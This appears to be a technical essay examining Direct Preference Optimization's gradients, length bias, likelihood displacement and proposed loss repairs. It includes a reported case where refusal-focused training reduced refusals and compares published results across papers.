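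The weight on each pair's gradient, $\sigma(-m)$, shrinks as the margin $m$ grows, from 0.5 at a margin of zero to 0.27 at 1 and 0.05 at 3. If length did inflate the margins of long winners, the weight would reduce those pairs' contribution to the gradient.

In the main text, Lu and colleagues describe the margin itself as the weight. That can't be right, because every margin starts at zero, so training would never begin. The derivation in their appendix has the correct weight, and they thank Shiyue Xu for correcting an error in the gradient equation of an earlier draft. But they still argue that overestimated rewards contribute more.

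The claim that rewards are overestimated also has a gap, since adding terms raises a sum only if the terms are positive. *Limite 1B* (2026), a technical report on a small model, doesn't address this gap either when it justifies averaging the log-ratio over tokens by saying that the summed margin grows with their number. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) reaches the opposite conclusion, that the summed loss penalises verbosity, because long responses have lower log-probabilities. But the reference model gives long responses low probabilities too. The log-ratio starts at zero for a response of any length, and its later sign depends on how training changes the tokens' probabilities.

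Shao and colleagues provide some evidence on that sign. They plotted the DPO loss of 1,000 random pairs against the difference in length between the two answers in each pair. The loss was large when the chosen answer was longer and small when it was shorter. Because the loss falls as the margin rises, pairs with a longer chosen answer had smaller margins, so the rewards of those answers were, if anything, underestimated.

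Like Lu and colleagues, Shao and colleagues conclude that DPO concentrates on long winners. In their case the conclusion does follow from the weight, since a smaller margin means a larger weight. But the two papers start from opposite claims about the margin, which can't both be true of the same model at the same moment. Lu and colleagues' reward curves don't show which claim is right, because they don't compare long and short winners within one model.

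Another result counts against the overestimation account. Lu and colleagues designed a corrected loss to remove the effect, but Ferrara and colleagues found that it produced longer answers than ordinary DPO on MultiPref.

The number of terms in the gradient still matters. If chosen answers are usually longer, more terms raise token probabilities than lower them, and the survey *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) says that the gradient then encourages verbosity. But this effect depends on which answers are labeled as chosen, and at the start of training, swapping the labels reverses it.

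The length effect also arises in RLHF. Lu and colleagues suggest that it is specific to DPO, contrasting DPO with RLHF, where the reward is a single number per response. But reinforcement learning also turns that number into an update by multiplying it by a sum of token gradients.

### Derivatives with respect to probabilities

*Length Desensitization in Direct Preference Optimization* takes a different route. It treats the loss as a function of two numbers, the policy's probabilities for the chosen and rejected responses, and differentiates with respect to each. In the notation used here, the results are

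$$\frac{\partial\mathcal{L}}{\partial\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)} = -\frac{\beta\,\sigma(-m_\theta)}{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}, \qquad \frac{\partial\mathcal{L}}{\partial\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)} = \frac{\beta\,\sigma(-m_\theta)}{\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)}.$$

The derivative of the loss with respect to the chosen response's probability is $\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)/\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)$ times as large, in absolute value, as the derivative with respect to the rejected response's probability. A long response has a tiny probability, so this ratio is enormous when the chosen response is the longer one. The paper infers that training then concentrates on making the long response more likely. When the rejected response is longer, training concentrates on making it less likely, so the paper predicts that such pairs need not teach the model to write short answers.

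The derivatives are correct, but training doesn't adjust a response's probability directly. It adjusts the model's parameters, and a response's probability changes with them at the rate

$$\nabla_\theta\,\pi_\theta(y\mid x) = \pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x).$$

A tiny probability makes the derivative in the first step very large and the rate of change in the second correspondingly small, so the two cancel and leave the token-level gradient derived above. The derivatives with respect to the log-probabilities are $-\beta\,\sigma(-m_\theta)$ and $+\beta\,\sigma(-m_\theta)$, which are equal in size whatever the response lengths.

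An example shows how much the ratio depends on the choice of variables. Suppose the chosen answer has 200 tokens, the rejected one has 100, and the average log-probability per token is −0.5. At the start of training, the same loss gives these ratios:

| Variables used for the two responses | Chosen derivative divided by rejected derivative |
|---|---|
| Probabilities | about $5\times10^{21}$ |
| Policy's probability divided by the reference model's | 1 |
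| Log-probabilities | 1 |

In *Towards Analyzing and Understanding the Limitations of DPO*, Feng, Qin and colleagues (2024) used the version in the second row to argue that DPO suppresses rejected responses faster than it promotes chosen ones. Their ratio equals $e^{-m_\theta/\beta}$, so it starts at 1 for every pair and falls as the margin grows. The paper on length desensitization builds on their analysis but uses raw probabilities, which introduce the dependence on length.

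In its measurements on UltraFeedback pairs with a longer chosen answer, ignoring the tokens beyond the length of the rejected answer raised the chosen answer's relative log-probability by 19.66 on average for Llama-2-13B-Chat, which corresponds to a factor of about 350 million in the probability ratio. This factor reflects how improbable any particular long text is, and it cancels out of the parameter update.

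Several later papers make related arguments to explain why DPO seems to act mainly on rejected responses. Yan, Miao and colleagues (2024), in *3D-Properties*, show that the derivative with respect to the rejected response's probability tends to infinity as that probability approaches zero. *InfoPO* (2025) infers an extremely large gradient in the same situation, and *Rethinking DPO* (2025) attributes the effect to the curvature of the logarithm. The infinity cancels in the same way. If only the rejected response becomes less likely, the margin grows and the weight of the whole pair shrinks towards zero. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* states the inequality for log-probabilities, for which the two derivatives are always equal.

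Equal derivatives don't guarantee equal changes, however. Let $g_w$ and $g_l$ be the gradients of the two responses' log-probabilities. A small training step of size $\eta$ on one pair changes those log-probabilities by approximately

$$\Delta\log\pi_\theta(y_w) = \eta\beta\sigma(-m_\theta)\big(\lVert g_w\rVert^2 - g_w\!\cdot g_l\big), \qquad \Delta\log\pi_\theta(y_l) = -\eta\beta\sigma(-m_\theta)\big(\lVert g_l\rVert^2 - g_w\!\cdot g_l\big).$$

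If the gradients are unrelated, their dot product $g_w\cdot g_l$ is zero and the response with the larger gradient moves more. That will usually be the longer one. With 200 and 100 tokens, and token gradients of similar size, the longer response's log-probability changes by between two and four times as much. (When the two answers are alike, the dot product is large and can even make the chosen answer less likely.)

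So the paper's qualitative picture partly holds. An update acts mostly on the longer answer, promoting it if it was chosen and suppressing it if it was rejected. But the imbalance is a factor of two to four, and it doesn't show that promotion affects length more than suppression does. At the first update, the two must affect length equally, because swapping the labels exactly reverses the gradient.

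### How drift creates an asymmetry

Once training is under way, the margins differ, and so do the weights. Suppose $\beta = 0.1$ and training has raised the log-probability of each token in the chosen answer by 0.02 and lowered that of each token in the rejected answer by 0.02. If the chosen answer has 200 tokens and the rejected one has 100, the margin is $0.1\times(200\times0.02 + 100\times0.02) = 0.6$. Swapping the lengths gives $0.1\times(100\times0.02 + 200\times0.02)$, which is also 0.6.

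Now suppose every token has become less likely, with log-ratios of −0.01 in the chosen answer and −0.03 in the rejected one. The margin is $0.1\times(-2+3) = 0.1$ when the chosen answer is longer and $0.1\times(-1+6) = 0.5$ when it is shorter. If every token has instead become more likely, with log-ratios of 0.03 in the chosen answer and 0.01 in the rejected one, the two margins are swapped. The table gives the margins, with $\sigma(-m)$ in brackets.

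| Log-ratio per token (chosen, rejected) | Chosen 200 tokens, rejected 100 | Chosen 100 tokens, rejected 200 |
|---|---|---|
| +0.02, −0.02 | 0.6 (0.35) | 0.6 (0.35) |
| −0.01, −0.03 | 0.1 (0.48) | 0.5 (0.38) |
| +0.03, +0.01 | 0.5 (0.38) | 0.1 (0.48) |

A general formula explains the pattern. Let $d$ be the average of the two per-token log-ratios, which measures how far all the training text has drifted up or down together, and let $g$ be the gap between them. Then

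$$m_\theta = \beta\left[d\,(T_w - T_l) + g\,\frac{T_w+T_l}{2}\right].$$

The difference in length matters only when $d$ isn't zero. Long winners have inflated margins, as Lu and colleagues claim, if the probability of the training text has risen, and reduced margins, as Shao and colleagues observed, if it has fallen. The second case is realistic because DPO often lowers the probability of both answers.

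The combined length of the two answers matters even without drift. With per-token log-ratios of ±0.02, two answers of 20 tokens have a margin of 0.08, and two answers of 400 tokens have a margin of 1.6. Pairs of long answers therefore lose weight sooner, and later training depends more on prompts with short answers. This effect does not favour the longer or the shorter answer within a pair.

The example assumes that all tokens in a response drift equally. Shao and colleagues found the largest changes at early positions, so the extra tokens of a long answer probably shift the margin less than the formula predicts.

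With downward drift, long winners get about a quarter more weight than short winners in the example. The extra weight partly corrects for the drift's larger effect on long answers, so it isn't purely a bias towards length. A long answer has more tokens, so the same drift per token lowers its total log-probability more. With balanced labels, the extra weight raises the long answer's total until its net fall is no larger than the short answer's. Whether this also makes the model write longer answers depends on how the model restores the total.

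### From token pushes to longer answers

A response ends when the model produces the end-of-text token, so training lengthens answers mainly by making that token less likely at the points where the model might stop. Making the 150th token of an answer more likely doesn't make the model more likely to reach that position.

A simplified model makes the connection exact. Suppose that at every position the model stops with the same probability $h$, and that training can adjust only the logit of stopping, $z = \log\frac{h}{1-h}$. Counting the end-of-text token, answers average $1/h$ tokens, so $h = 0.01$ gives an average of 100. For an answer of $T$ tokens, the derivative of its log-probability with respect to $z$ is $1 - hT$. Subtracting the rejected answer's derivative from the chosen one's leaves

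$$(1-hT_w) - (1-hT_l) = h\,(T_l - T_w).$$

A pair with a chosen answer of 200 tokens and a rejected one of 100 changes the stopping logit by −1 times the pair's weight and the step size. The reverse pair changes it by +1 times the same factors. Because all weights are equal at first, the first update depends only on the average difference in length between chosen and rejected answers. If the averages match, the update leaves the tendency to stop unchanged. Later updates can still change it if the length differences are skewed, because by then the weights differ between pairs.

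The same model shows how long answers would become if training reached the optimum. Suppose the two answers in every pair differ by 100 tokens, $\beta$ is 0.1 and the reference model averages 100 tokens. If the longer answer wins half the time, the optimal policy also averages 100 tokens. If it wins 51% of the time, the average rises to 166 tokens, and at 52% it rises to about 490. Above roughly 52.5%, the loss keeps falling as the chance of stopping approaches zero, so no finite average length is optimal.

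Malladi (2024) warns of this possibility in general terms in *The Hidden Infinity in Preference Learning*, noting that the sum $Z(x)$ in DPO's derivation may be infinite unless responses have a maximum length or the reward falls as they get longer. Real models have length caps, stop for content-related reasons, and usually finish training well before the optimum. Still, the calculation shows that amplification alone can cause extreme lengthening.

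Malladi's argument for dividing log-probabilities by length also concerns the labels. Malladi assumes that AI labellers give higher rewards to longer responses, and offers the division as one way to keep the model from learning that preference. Malladi describes the derivation as hand-wavy and says that it works backwards from the method it justifies.

Drift changes the result even when the labels are balanced. Suppose training has shifted the log-probability of every ordinary token in the training answers by an amount $c$, and call the reference model's stopping probability $h_0$. The margin becomes

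$$m_\theta = \beta\,(T_w-T_l)\left[\log\frac{1-h}{1-h_0} + c\right].$$

When the labels are balanced, the loss is lowest where the bracket is zero. If $c = -0.005$, meaning each token of the training answers has become half a percent less likely, the loss is lowest at a stopping probability of about 0.005, and the average answer grows from 100 tokens to almost 200. If $c = +0.005$, the average answer shrinks to 67 tokens.

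This happens because lowering the probability of stopping is one way to restore the total log-probability of the long training answers. The probability that the words in those answers lost has gone to other words, which the model now writes instead. The text it generates therefore has no lost probability to restore, so the lower probability of stopping just makes its answers longer.

This kind of quirk would be objective-driven, since it depends on the loss comparing sums over tokens. The weak point is the assumption that the drift stays fixed, because real training could restore the total by making the original words more likely again, without changing length. The derivation therefore shows how DPO could lengthen answers on balanced data, but only measuring a real run can establish whether it does.

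### Measuring the effect in a real run

Published lengths show why these measurements are needed. Two studies trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct with DPO on UltraFeedback at $\beta = 0.1$, then measured its answers on AlpacaEval 2. The average length barely moved in the study by Lu and colleagues, from 421 tokens to 422, but rose from 326 to 393 in the paper on length desensitization. Lu and colleagues attribute the stability to the model's extensive earlier training, but both teams started from the same released model. Lu and colleagues made three passes through the data, while the other team made one. The two teams' figures for the model before DPO also disagree, so they must have sampled or counted differently. Final lengths alone can't show which of these differences mattered.

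Before training, every pair should have the same loss, so the first check is whether a plot of loss against length difference is flat. A slope would point to an error in the code, such as cutting off the responses at different points for the two models.

During training, researchers can save the two summed log-ratios and the two lengths for each pair in a fixed held-out set. They can then estimate the drift $d$ and the gap $g$ by fitting the margin formula at several checkpoints. The held-out set should include long winners and short winners of similar quality, because otherwise a difference in margin could reflect how hard the pairs are to judge. The plot by Shao and colleagues has this limitation, so its long winners may have had larger losses for a reason other than drift.

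The measurements also have to use log-ratios. The paper on length desensitization plots the difference between the policy's own log-probabilities and says that this difference reflects the implicit reward. But such a plot slopes with length even before training begins, because it doesn't subtract the reference model's log-probabilities.

The size, or norm, of a pair's gradient measures how much that pair contributes. Researchers need to compute the norm for each pair separately because a batch gradient combines the contributions. They can then group the pairs by length difference to separate length's effect through the weight from its effect through the token terms. At the first step, all the weights are equal, so any pattern in the norms must come from the token terms. At later steps, dividing each norm by $\beta\,\sigma(-m)$ removes the effect of the weight.

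However, a large norm doesn't show whether a pair pushes the model toward longer or shorter responses. Norms are also only a rough guide to how far the model moves, because AdamW, the optimiser that both Lu and colleagues and Shao and colleagues used, rescales the update to each parameter. A more direct test is to apply a small update from a group of pairs to a copy of the model and measure how the probability of the end-of-text token changes.

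For that test, researchers can cut the reference model's answers at the ends of sentences and paragraphs, then measure the probability of stopping at each of these cuts throughout the training run. Because the text is fixed, changes in what the model writes don't affect the comparison.

The results are most informative when compared with a second run on balanced labels. If the probability of stopping falls with the original labels but holds steady with balanced ones, the labels are responsible for the extra length. If it falls in both runs and $d$ is negative in the balanced one, the drift mechanism becomes a serious candidate. If it falls in both while $d$ stays near zero, something else must be the cause.

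One such cause is a missing end-of-text token, which can result from using that token as padding or from capping the length of training examples. In the simplified model, an answer without the token contributes $-hT$ to the stopping logit instead of $1-hT$. At $h = 0.01$, removing the token from a chosen answer pushes the model away from stopping as strongly as adding 100 tokens to that answer would. Removing it from a rejected answer has the opposite effect, so researchers should count missing end-of-text tokens separately for chosen and rejected answers.

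## When training makes the preferred answer less likely

Downward drift in DPO can make even the chosen answer less likely, although the labels mark it as the better one. In *Gradient-Gated DPO*, Mouiche and Bahi (2026) trained the small model Pythia-410M on the HH conversations, and the log-probability of the chosen answers fell by 11.9 on average. A fall of that size makes an answer about 150,000 times less likely. The log-probability of the rejected answers fell by 26.35, so the margin between the two still grew.

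Several groups noticed this in 2024. Pal and colleagues produced it in controlled settings using pairs that differ by only a few words, and added a term to the DPO loss to counteract it. *Unintentional Unalignment* (Razin, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) named the effect likelihood displacement and defined it as a fall in the average log-probability of the chosen responses over training, even though the loss also falls.

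### Two outcomes with the same loss

Suppose a model can give only one of three one-word answers to a question, and a preference pair marks "No" as better than "Never". The table shows two possible results of training at $\beta = 0.1$.

| | No (chosen) | Never (rejected) | Yes | DPO loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 60% | 30% | 10% | 0.693 |
| Outcome A | 78% | 13% | 9% | 0.640 |
| Outcome B | 37.5% | 6.25% | 56.25% | 0.640 |

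In both outcomes the ratio of No to Never rises from 2 to 6, so the margin is $0.1 \times \log 3 = 0.11$ and the loss is the same. Yes isn't in the pair, so the loss doesn't depend on how the remaining probability is divided. Razin and colleagues call displacement benign when the lost probability goes to answers about as good as the chosen one, and catastrophic when it goes to much worse ones, as in outcome B.

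The KL penalty in the original RLHF objective should rule out outcome B unless Yes has a high reward, but the pair contains no information about that reward. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (Pipano, Sabach and colleagues, 2026) proves that the DPO loss also follows from a second objective, whose penalty covers only the answers in the dataset. If training multiplies an answer's probability by $t$, this penalty contains a term proportional to $t\log t$, which is lowest at $t = 1/e$, or about 0.37. If some answer outside the dataset has at least as high a reward as every answer in it, the best policy under this objective cuts every dataset answer, including the chosen ones, to about 37% of its reference probability or less. The proof concerns only the optimum, so it shows what the loss permits but doesn't predict what a training run will do.

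*Reinforcement Learning for Scalable and Trustworthy Intelligent Systems* (2026) summarises a stronger argument that DPO inevitably lowers the chosen answer's likelihood. If the chosen answers are typical of what the reference model writes, the average of $\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ over them is minus a KL divergence, which can't be positive. That premise is reasonable for a model just fine-tuned on the chosen answers. It doesn't hold in general, and Razin and colleagues found subsets of ordinary preference data on which DPO made the chosen answers more likely.

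### Why similar answers fall together

Which outcome training reaches depends on how the model represents the words. A language model condenses the text so far into a list of numbers, the hidden embedding $h$, and stores another such list, $W_z$, for every token $z$ in its vocabulary. The logit of a token is the dot product $W_z \cdot h$. When both answers are single tokens, a DPO update moves $h$ in the direction $W_{y_w} - W_{y_l}$. Razin and colleagues show that the log-probability of any third token then changes at a rate proportional to

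$$W_z\cdot\big(W_{y_w} - W_{y_l}\big) + c,$$

where $c$ is the same for every such token.

To see how this can produce outcome B, replace each list with a single number: +1 for Yes, −1 for No and −2 for Never. Subtracting Never from No gives +1, which points towards Yes. Moving $h$ by $\log 3$ in that direction multiplies the weight of Yes by 3, divides that of No by 3 and divides that of Never by 9. Rescaling the weights to add up to one gives exactly the percentages in the table. The negative meaning that No and Never share has cancelled out in the subtraction. (A real update also changes the lists $W_z$, which pushes the chosen token up, so No falls only if the movement of $h$ outweighs this.)

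Razin and colleagues tested single-token answers on three models, OLMo-1B, Gemma-2B and Llama-3-8B. Each prompt asked whether the model would say a certain statement, and each run trained on one prompt for 100 steps. The preferred token's probability fell sharply at some point during training in every combination of model and word pair they highlight. It dropped from 0.99 to 0.03 when they trained Llama-3-8B to prefer Yes over No, and from 0.85 to 0.01 when they trained OLMo-1B to prefer No over Never.

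These are the largest falls between any two steps, and many were temporary. In four of the six combinations, the chosen token was more likely on average after 100 steps than before training, so those runs show no displacement under the before-and-after definition. In the OLMo runs with No and Never, the opposite answer, Yes, had briefly gained 40 percentage points by step five. By step 25 most of the probability had moved to "no" in lower case with a space in front, a different token from "No", so the lasting change was mostly in spelling.

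The experiments weaken several earlier explanations. Other researchers had attributed displacement to limited model capacity, interference between training examples, or the supervised stage before DPO. Razin and colleagues saw it in an 8-billion-parameter model, when training on a single example, and in models that had skipped the supervised stage. These factors may make displacement worse, but it can occur without them.

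### Scoring the pairs

Longer answers have a hidden embedding at every position. Let $H_w$ be the sum of these embeddings over the chosen answer and $H_l$ the sum over the rejected one. Razin and colleagues define the centred hidden embedding similarity, or CHES, as

$$\text{CHES} = H_w\cdot H_l - \lVert H_w\rVert^2.$$

A high score predicts that the chosen answer will become less likely. The formula uses hidden embeddings instead of gradients, but it resembles the condition for the first DPO update, where the chosen answer becomes less likely if $g_w \cdot g_l$ exceeds $\lVert g_w\rVert^2$. The score simplifies the exact result, which weights each pair of positions by a coefficient between −2 and 2. Razin and colleagues set all the coefficients to 1 because about 69% of them are positive.

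They checked the score on UltraFeedback by training separate models on subsets of 512 pairs, taken from five points between the lowest and highest scores. Without exception, the higher the subset's score, the more the chosen answers' log-probability fell, and on the lowest-scoring pairs it rose. Edit distance, the similarity measure Pal and colleagues had suggested, didn't predict the falls.

The score also depends on length. Nearly all the dot products between hidden embeddings of different answers are positive (over 99% for Llama-3-8B). In the extreme case where every position has the same embedding $h$, the score becomes

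$$T_w\,(T_l - T_w)\,\lVert h\rVert^2,$$

which is positive exactly when the rejected answer is longer. Razin and colleagues did find that high-scoring pairs often have a longer rejected answer. Displacement should therefore be worst where the shorter answer wins. This might explain why short-chosen pairs did so much damage in the experiment by Lu and colleagues under the DPO loss and almost none under a length-corrected one, but checking would require the log-probabilities of the chosen answers in those runs.

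It also means discarding high-scoring pairs could leave a dataset in which the longer answer usually wins, replacing one quirk with another. Razin and colleagues therefore filter with a version of the score that averages the embeddings instead of summing them.

### Fewer refusals from training to refuse

A striking case of displacement comes from safety training. Razin and colleagues tried to make two models, Gemma-2B-IT and Llama-3-8B-Instruct, refuse more unsafe requests, though both already refused most of them. Each model generated two answers to each of 435 unsafe prompts from the SORRY-Bench test. A judge model labeled each answer as a refusal or not, and if only one was a refusal, it became the preferred answer. If both or neither were refusals, a reward model chose the preferred answer. The researchers then trained each model with DPO on the answer pairs from 85% of the prompts.

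| Model | Refusal rate before DPO | Refusal rate after DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2B-IT | 80.5% | 54.8% |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 74.4% | 33.4% |

These rates are for the training prompts, and the drops on the held-out prompts were similar. Training for helpfulness often makes a model less cautious, but this data was meant only to teach refusal.

For over 70% of the prompts, both answers were refusals. DPO made both the chosen and rejected refusals less likely, and some of the lost probability went to answers that complied. An audit of the labels would have suggested the opposite result, because the refusal was the chosen answer in every pair with exactly one refusal. But such an audit leaves out pairs whose answers are the same type, and those were the ones with high CHES scores. When Razin and colleagues trained on only the pairs with two refusals, refusal rates dropped as they had with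 the full dataset. Rates also dropped when they trained on only the pairs with no refusals, which is less surprising because the chosen answers in those pairs comply.

Displacement is probably harmless in much ordinary chat training, where many answers are acceptable and DPO generally improves the model. Mathematics is more like refusal. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) notes that few answers to a problem are correct, so probability lost by the preferred answer is likely to go to wrong ones. It also notes that several studies found DPO lowered scores in mathematics and reasoning.

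### The squeezing effect

Lowering the log-probability of a rejected token by gradient descent raises the logit of every other token in proportion to its current probability $p_k$, so tokens that are already likely gain the most. In *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, Ren and Sutherland (2024) call this the squeezing effect.

For example, suppose four tokens have probabilities of 70%, 20%, 9% and 1%, and training pushes down the last one, the rejected token, with a step size of 1. The logits change by +0.70, +0.20, +0.09 and −0.99, and the new probabilities are 80.3%, 13.9%, 5.6% and 0.2%. The rejected token lost less than one percentage point, but the leading token gained about ten, nearly all from the two middle tokens.

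In reinforcement learning, the push on a rejected token can fade as the token becomes rare. *Anchored Policy Optimization* (2026) gives a formula for lowering an error token's probability in which the change in each logit is also proportional to that probability. DPO works on the log-probability, so this factor is missing, and an already rare token gets almost the full push, limited only by the pair's weight. At $\beta = 0.1$, even a gap as large as the one Mouiche and Bahi measured would leave a pair with 38% of its initial weight.

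Ren and Sutherland tested this with Pythia and Qwen1.5 models of up to 2.8 billion parameters, training on 5,000 pairs from HH or UltraFeedback. During DPO, the chosen and rejected answers, rephrasings of both, and unrelated text all became less likely. To find where the probability had gone, they took the most likely token at each position of the chosen answer and added up the log-probabilities. This total rose from −113 to −63 over eight passes through the data. The model was putting much more probability on its top choice at each step, which Ren and Sutherland suggest could make it repeat phrases. The most likely token can change during training, though, so the total doesn't track one fixed answer.

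If squeezing is worst when the rejected answer is unlikely, making that answer more likely before DPO should help. Ren and Sutherland therefore first fine-tuned a model on both the chosen and the rejected answers. During DPO, its other answers lost probability more slowly. Before DPO, this model was slightly worse than one fine-tuned only on chosen answers, winning 47% of comparisons against it with ChatGPT as the judge. After four passes of DPO, it won 69% with ChatGPT as the judge and 60% with Claude.

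### Does squeezing explain the fall of the chosen answer?

Razin and colleagues argue that it can't be the whole explanation. Ren and Sutherland's mathematical analysis keeps the hidden embedding fixed and considers only the downward push on the rejected token. DPO also pushes the chosen token up, and with both pushes in place its log-probability changes at a rate proportional to

$$\big(1 - \pi_\theta(y_w\mid x) + \pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)\big)\,\lVert h\rVert^2,$$

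which is never negative. So in this setting the chosen token can't become less likely, however strong the squeezing. The proof covers only one prompt with single-token answers. Razin and colleagues' own equations for several prompts allow one prompt's pair to lower another's chosen token through the shared lists $W_z$, even with fixed embeddings, so squeezing could still contribute in a real dataset. The refusal experiment is harder to explain by squeezing alone, because the rejected answers came from the model itself and so were less likely to be improbable.

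Mouiche and Bahi's results also suggest that squeezing and displacement are partly separate, at least in a model as small as Pythia-410M. When they reproduced the squeezing on that model, the log-probability of unrelated responses fell by 27.55, while that of the most likely tokens rose by 5.85. Fine-tuning on the rejected answers first, as Ren and Sutherland had proposed, reduced the fall in unrelated responses to 20.27, but the chosen answers still fell by 12.2, about as much as before.

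A gate, a factor that weakens the push on a rejected answer once it is already unlikely, worked better. With the gate, the log-probability of chosen answers rose by 1.2 to 1.3, and that of unrelated responses fell by only 1.4 to 3.9. This is fairly direct evidence that continuing to push down unlikely answers causes the damage. However, the gate also keeps the margin smaller, which prolongs the upward push on the chosen answer, and this could also explain the improvement. *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025) attributes the damage to the same downward push in models that process images as well as text.

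*Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) shows mathematically that changing the optimiser can also reduce squeezing.

### What the remedies show about the cause

Filtering keeps the DPO loss and removes the pairs most likely to cause displacement. In the refusal experiment, Razin and colleagues kept the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-normalised CHES scores, and refusal rates rose instead of falling. Keeping up to 15% worked as well, but refusal rates dropped again when they kept more. Since 5% is only about 18 pairs, the filtered run also involved far less training. That alone could have prevented much of the drop, but it wouldn't explain why refusals increased. Training on a random 5% of the pairs would show how much the choice of pairs contributed.

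Another run used human-labelled pairs instead, each containing a clear refusal and a clear non-refusal from a variety of models. The chosen answers became more likely and refusals didn't drop. But this run used one-fifth of the original learning rate, so it is a less controlled comparison than the filtered run, which kept the original rate.

Anchoring keeps the pairs and changes the loss, by adding a term that rewards a high probability for the chosen answer:

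$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} - \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\big[\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)\big].$$

For a single pair, the anchor adds $\lambda\lVert g_w\rVert^2$ to the rate at which the chosen answer's log-probability changes, and a large enough $\lambda$ makes the total positive. The anchor prevented the drop in refusals, but filtering raised refusals more, even though Razin and colleagues had chosen the $\lambda$ that gave the highest refusal rate on the training prompts.

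The anchor's success shows that training on these pairs doesn't have to cause displacement. It is weaker evidence about the mechanism, because a term that raises the chosen answer's likelihood would offset a fall from any cause. *The Alignment Tax Is Graded* (2026) used such a term and found little decline in the likelihood of the chosen answers, but didn't test whether that likelihood would have fallen without the term.

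Pipano and colleagues changed the penalty instead. Their loss, SquaredPO, strengthens the pull towards the reference model for any answer whose probability has dropped. They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on Reddit summaries for four passes. Of the chosen answers that became less likely in the first pass, 99.63% kept losing probability in every later pass under DPO, compared with 4.21% under SquaredPO. Chosen answers still lost probability on average under SquaredPO, but less than under DPO. With GPT-4 as the judge, DPO's win rate against the starting model dropped from 51.8% after one pass to 34.7% after four, while SquaredPO's stayed near 51%. The win rates did not clearly differ after one pass, so the amount of training matters as well.

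The drop in refusals comes from an interaction between the pairs and the loss, since changing either can prevent it. The definition of a data-driven quirk has a gap here, because it refers to changing the labels but not to changing which pairs are used. Razin and colleagues got similar results when they chose the winner at random in pairs of the same type, so it hardly mattered which of two refusals was labelled as preferred. Relabelling those pairs would probably not have helped, but removing them did. An engineer who changes only the labels could therefore attribute to the objective a quirk they could fix by choosing different pairs.

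## Changing the loss while keeping the data

The complementary experiment to relabelling keeps the preference pairs and the starting model and changes only the loss. If answers come out shorter, that alone doesn't show that the old loss had lengthened them. Several teams have run this experiment on answer length, but most were looking for a better training method rather than a cause, which limits what their results show.

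### Four changes to the margin

The four best-known repairs keep the form of the DPO loss, $-\log\sigma(\text{margin})$, and change the margin inside it. Park and colleagues added a length penalty. They charged the policy $\alpha$ for every token in the original RLHF objective and then repeated the derivation of DPO, which gives the margin

$$m_\theta + \alpha\,(T_w - T_l),$$

where $T_w$ and $T_l$ are the numbers of tokens in the chosen and rejected answers. When the chosen answer is longer, the extra term raises the margin, so the pair gets less weight and the model learns less from it. Pairs with a shorter chosen answer get more weight.

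Meng, Xia and Chen (2024), in *SimPO*, averaged the log-probability over the tokens instead of summing it:

$$\frac{\beta}{T_w}\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x) - \frac{\beta}{T_l}\log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x) - \gamma.$$

SimPO also drops the reference model and requires the chosen answer to lead by a target margin $\gamma$. Because it makes three changes at once, a difference in answer length between SimPO and DPO models doesn't show what the averaging did. When Meng and colleagues removed only the averaging, the model wrote longer and worse answers. But without averaging or a reference model, a long answer starts with a much lower score than a short one, because every token lowers its log-probability. DPO's log-ratios start at zero for answers of any length, so the result may not hold for DPO.

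SamPO, the repair that Lu and colleagues proposed, keeps the reference model and compares equal numbers of tokens. If $s_t(y)$ is the log-ratio of token $t$, the margin is

$$\beta\sum_{t\in S_w} s_t(y_w) - \beta\sum_{t\in S_l} s_t(y_l),$$

where $S_w$ and $S_l$ are random samples of $\min(T_w,T_l)$ tokens from each answer. The sum over a random sample is, on average, the mean log-ratio times the size of the sample. SamPO therefore amounts to averaging each answer's log-ratios and multiplying both averages by the length of the shorter answer, with some added noise.

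LD-DPO, from *Length Desensitization in Direct Preference Optimization*, counts every token up to the length of the shorter answer, $T_{\min}$, and discounts the excess tokens of the longer one. It replaces the log-probability of each answer with

$$\log\hat\pi_\theta(y\mid x) = \sum_{t\le T_{\min}}\log\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t}) + \rho\sum_{t>T_{\min}}\log\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t}).$$

With $\rho = 1$ this is ordinary DPO, and with $\rho = 0$ the excess tokens don't count at all.

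Averaging log-probabilities over tokens doesn't remove the effect of a length preference in the labels. In the simplified model where an answer stops with probability $h$ at every token, a DPO pair pushes the stopping logit by $h(T_l - T_w)$, times the pair's weight. Averaging changes this to $1/T_w - 1/T_l$, which is smaller in magnitude but still negative whenever the chosen answer is longer, so raters who favour long answers still teach the model to stop later.

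### Output lengths on the same pairs

Lu et al. and the LD-DPO team each compared several losses on UltraFeedback, holding the data and most settings fixed. The table gives average answer lengths in tokens on AlpacaEval 2, with length-controlled win rates in brackets. The first two columns are from Lu et al. and the third is from the LD-DPO team.

| | Tulu 2 13B | Llama 3 8B Instruct, first team | Llama 3 8B Instruct, second team |
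|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 262 (10.0%) | 421 (22.9%) | 326 (38.3%) |
| DPO | 372 (15.0%) | 422 (23.2%) | 393 (40.2%) |
| Length penalty | 250 (13.4%) | 377 (27.4%) | 318 (41.1%) |
| SimPO | 336 (7.8%) | 375 (31.3%) | 374 (39.1%) |
| SamPO | 339 (17.6%) | 375 (32.0%) | 368 (40.8%) |
| LD-DPO | – | – | 308 (44.0%) |

Every repair produced shorter answers than DPO in all three columns. The LD-DPO paper repeated its comparison on six starting models from the Llama 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2 families. On AlpacaEval 2, LD-DPO's answers were 8% to 39% shorter than DPO's (the paper's summary rounds this to 10–40%), and LD-DPO had the highest length-controlled win rate for all six models.

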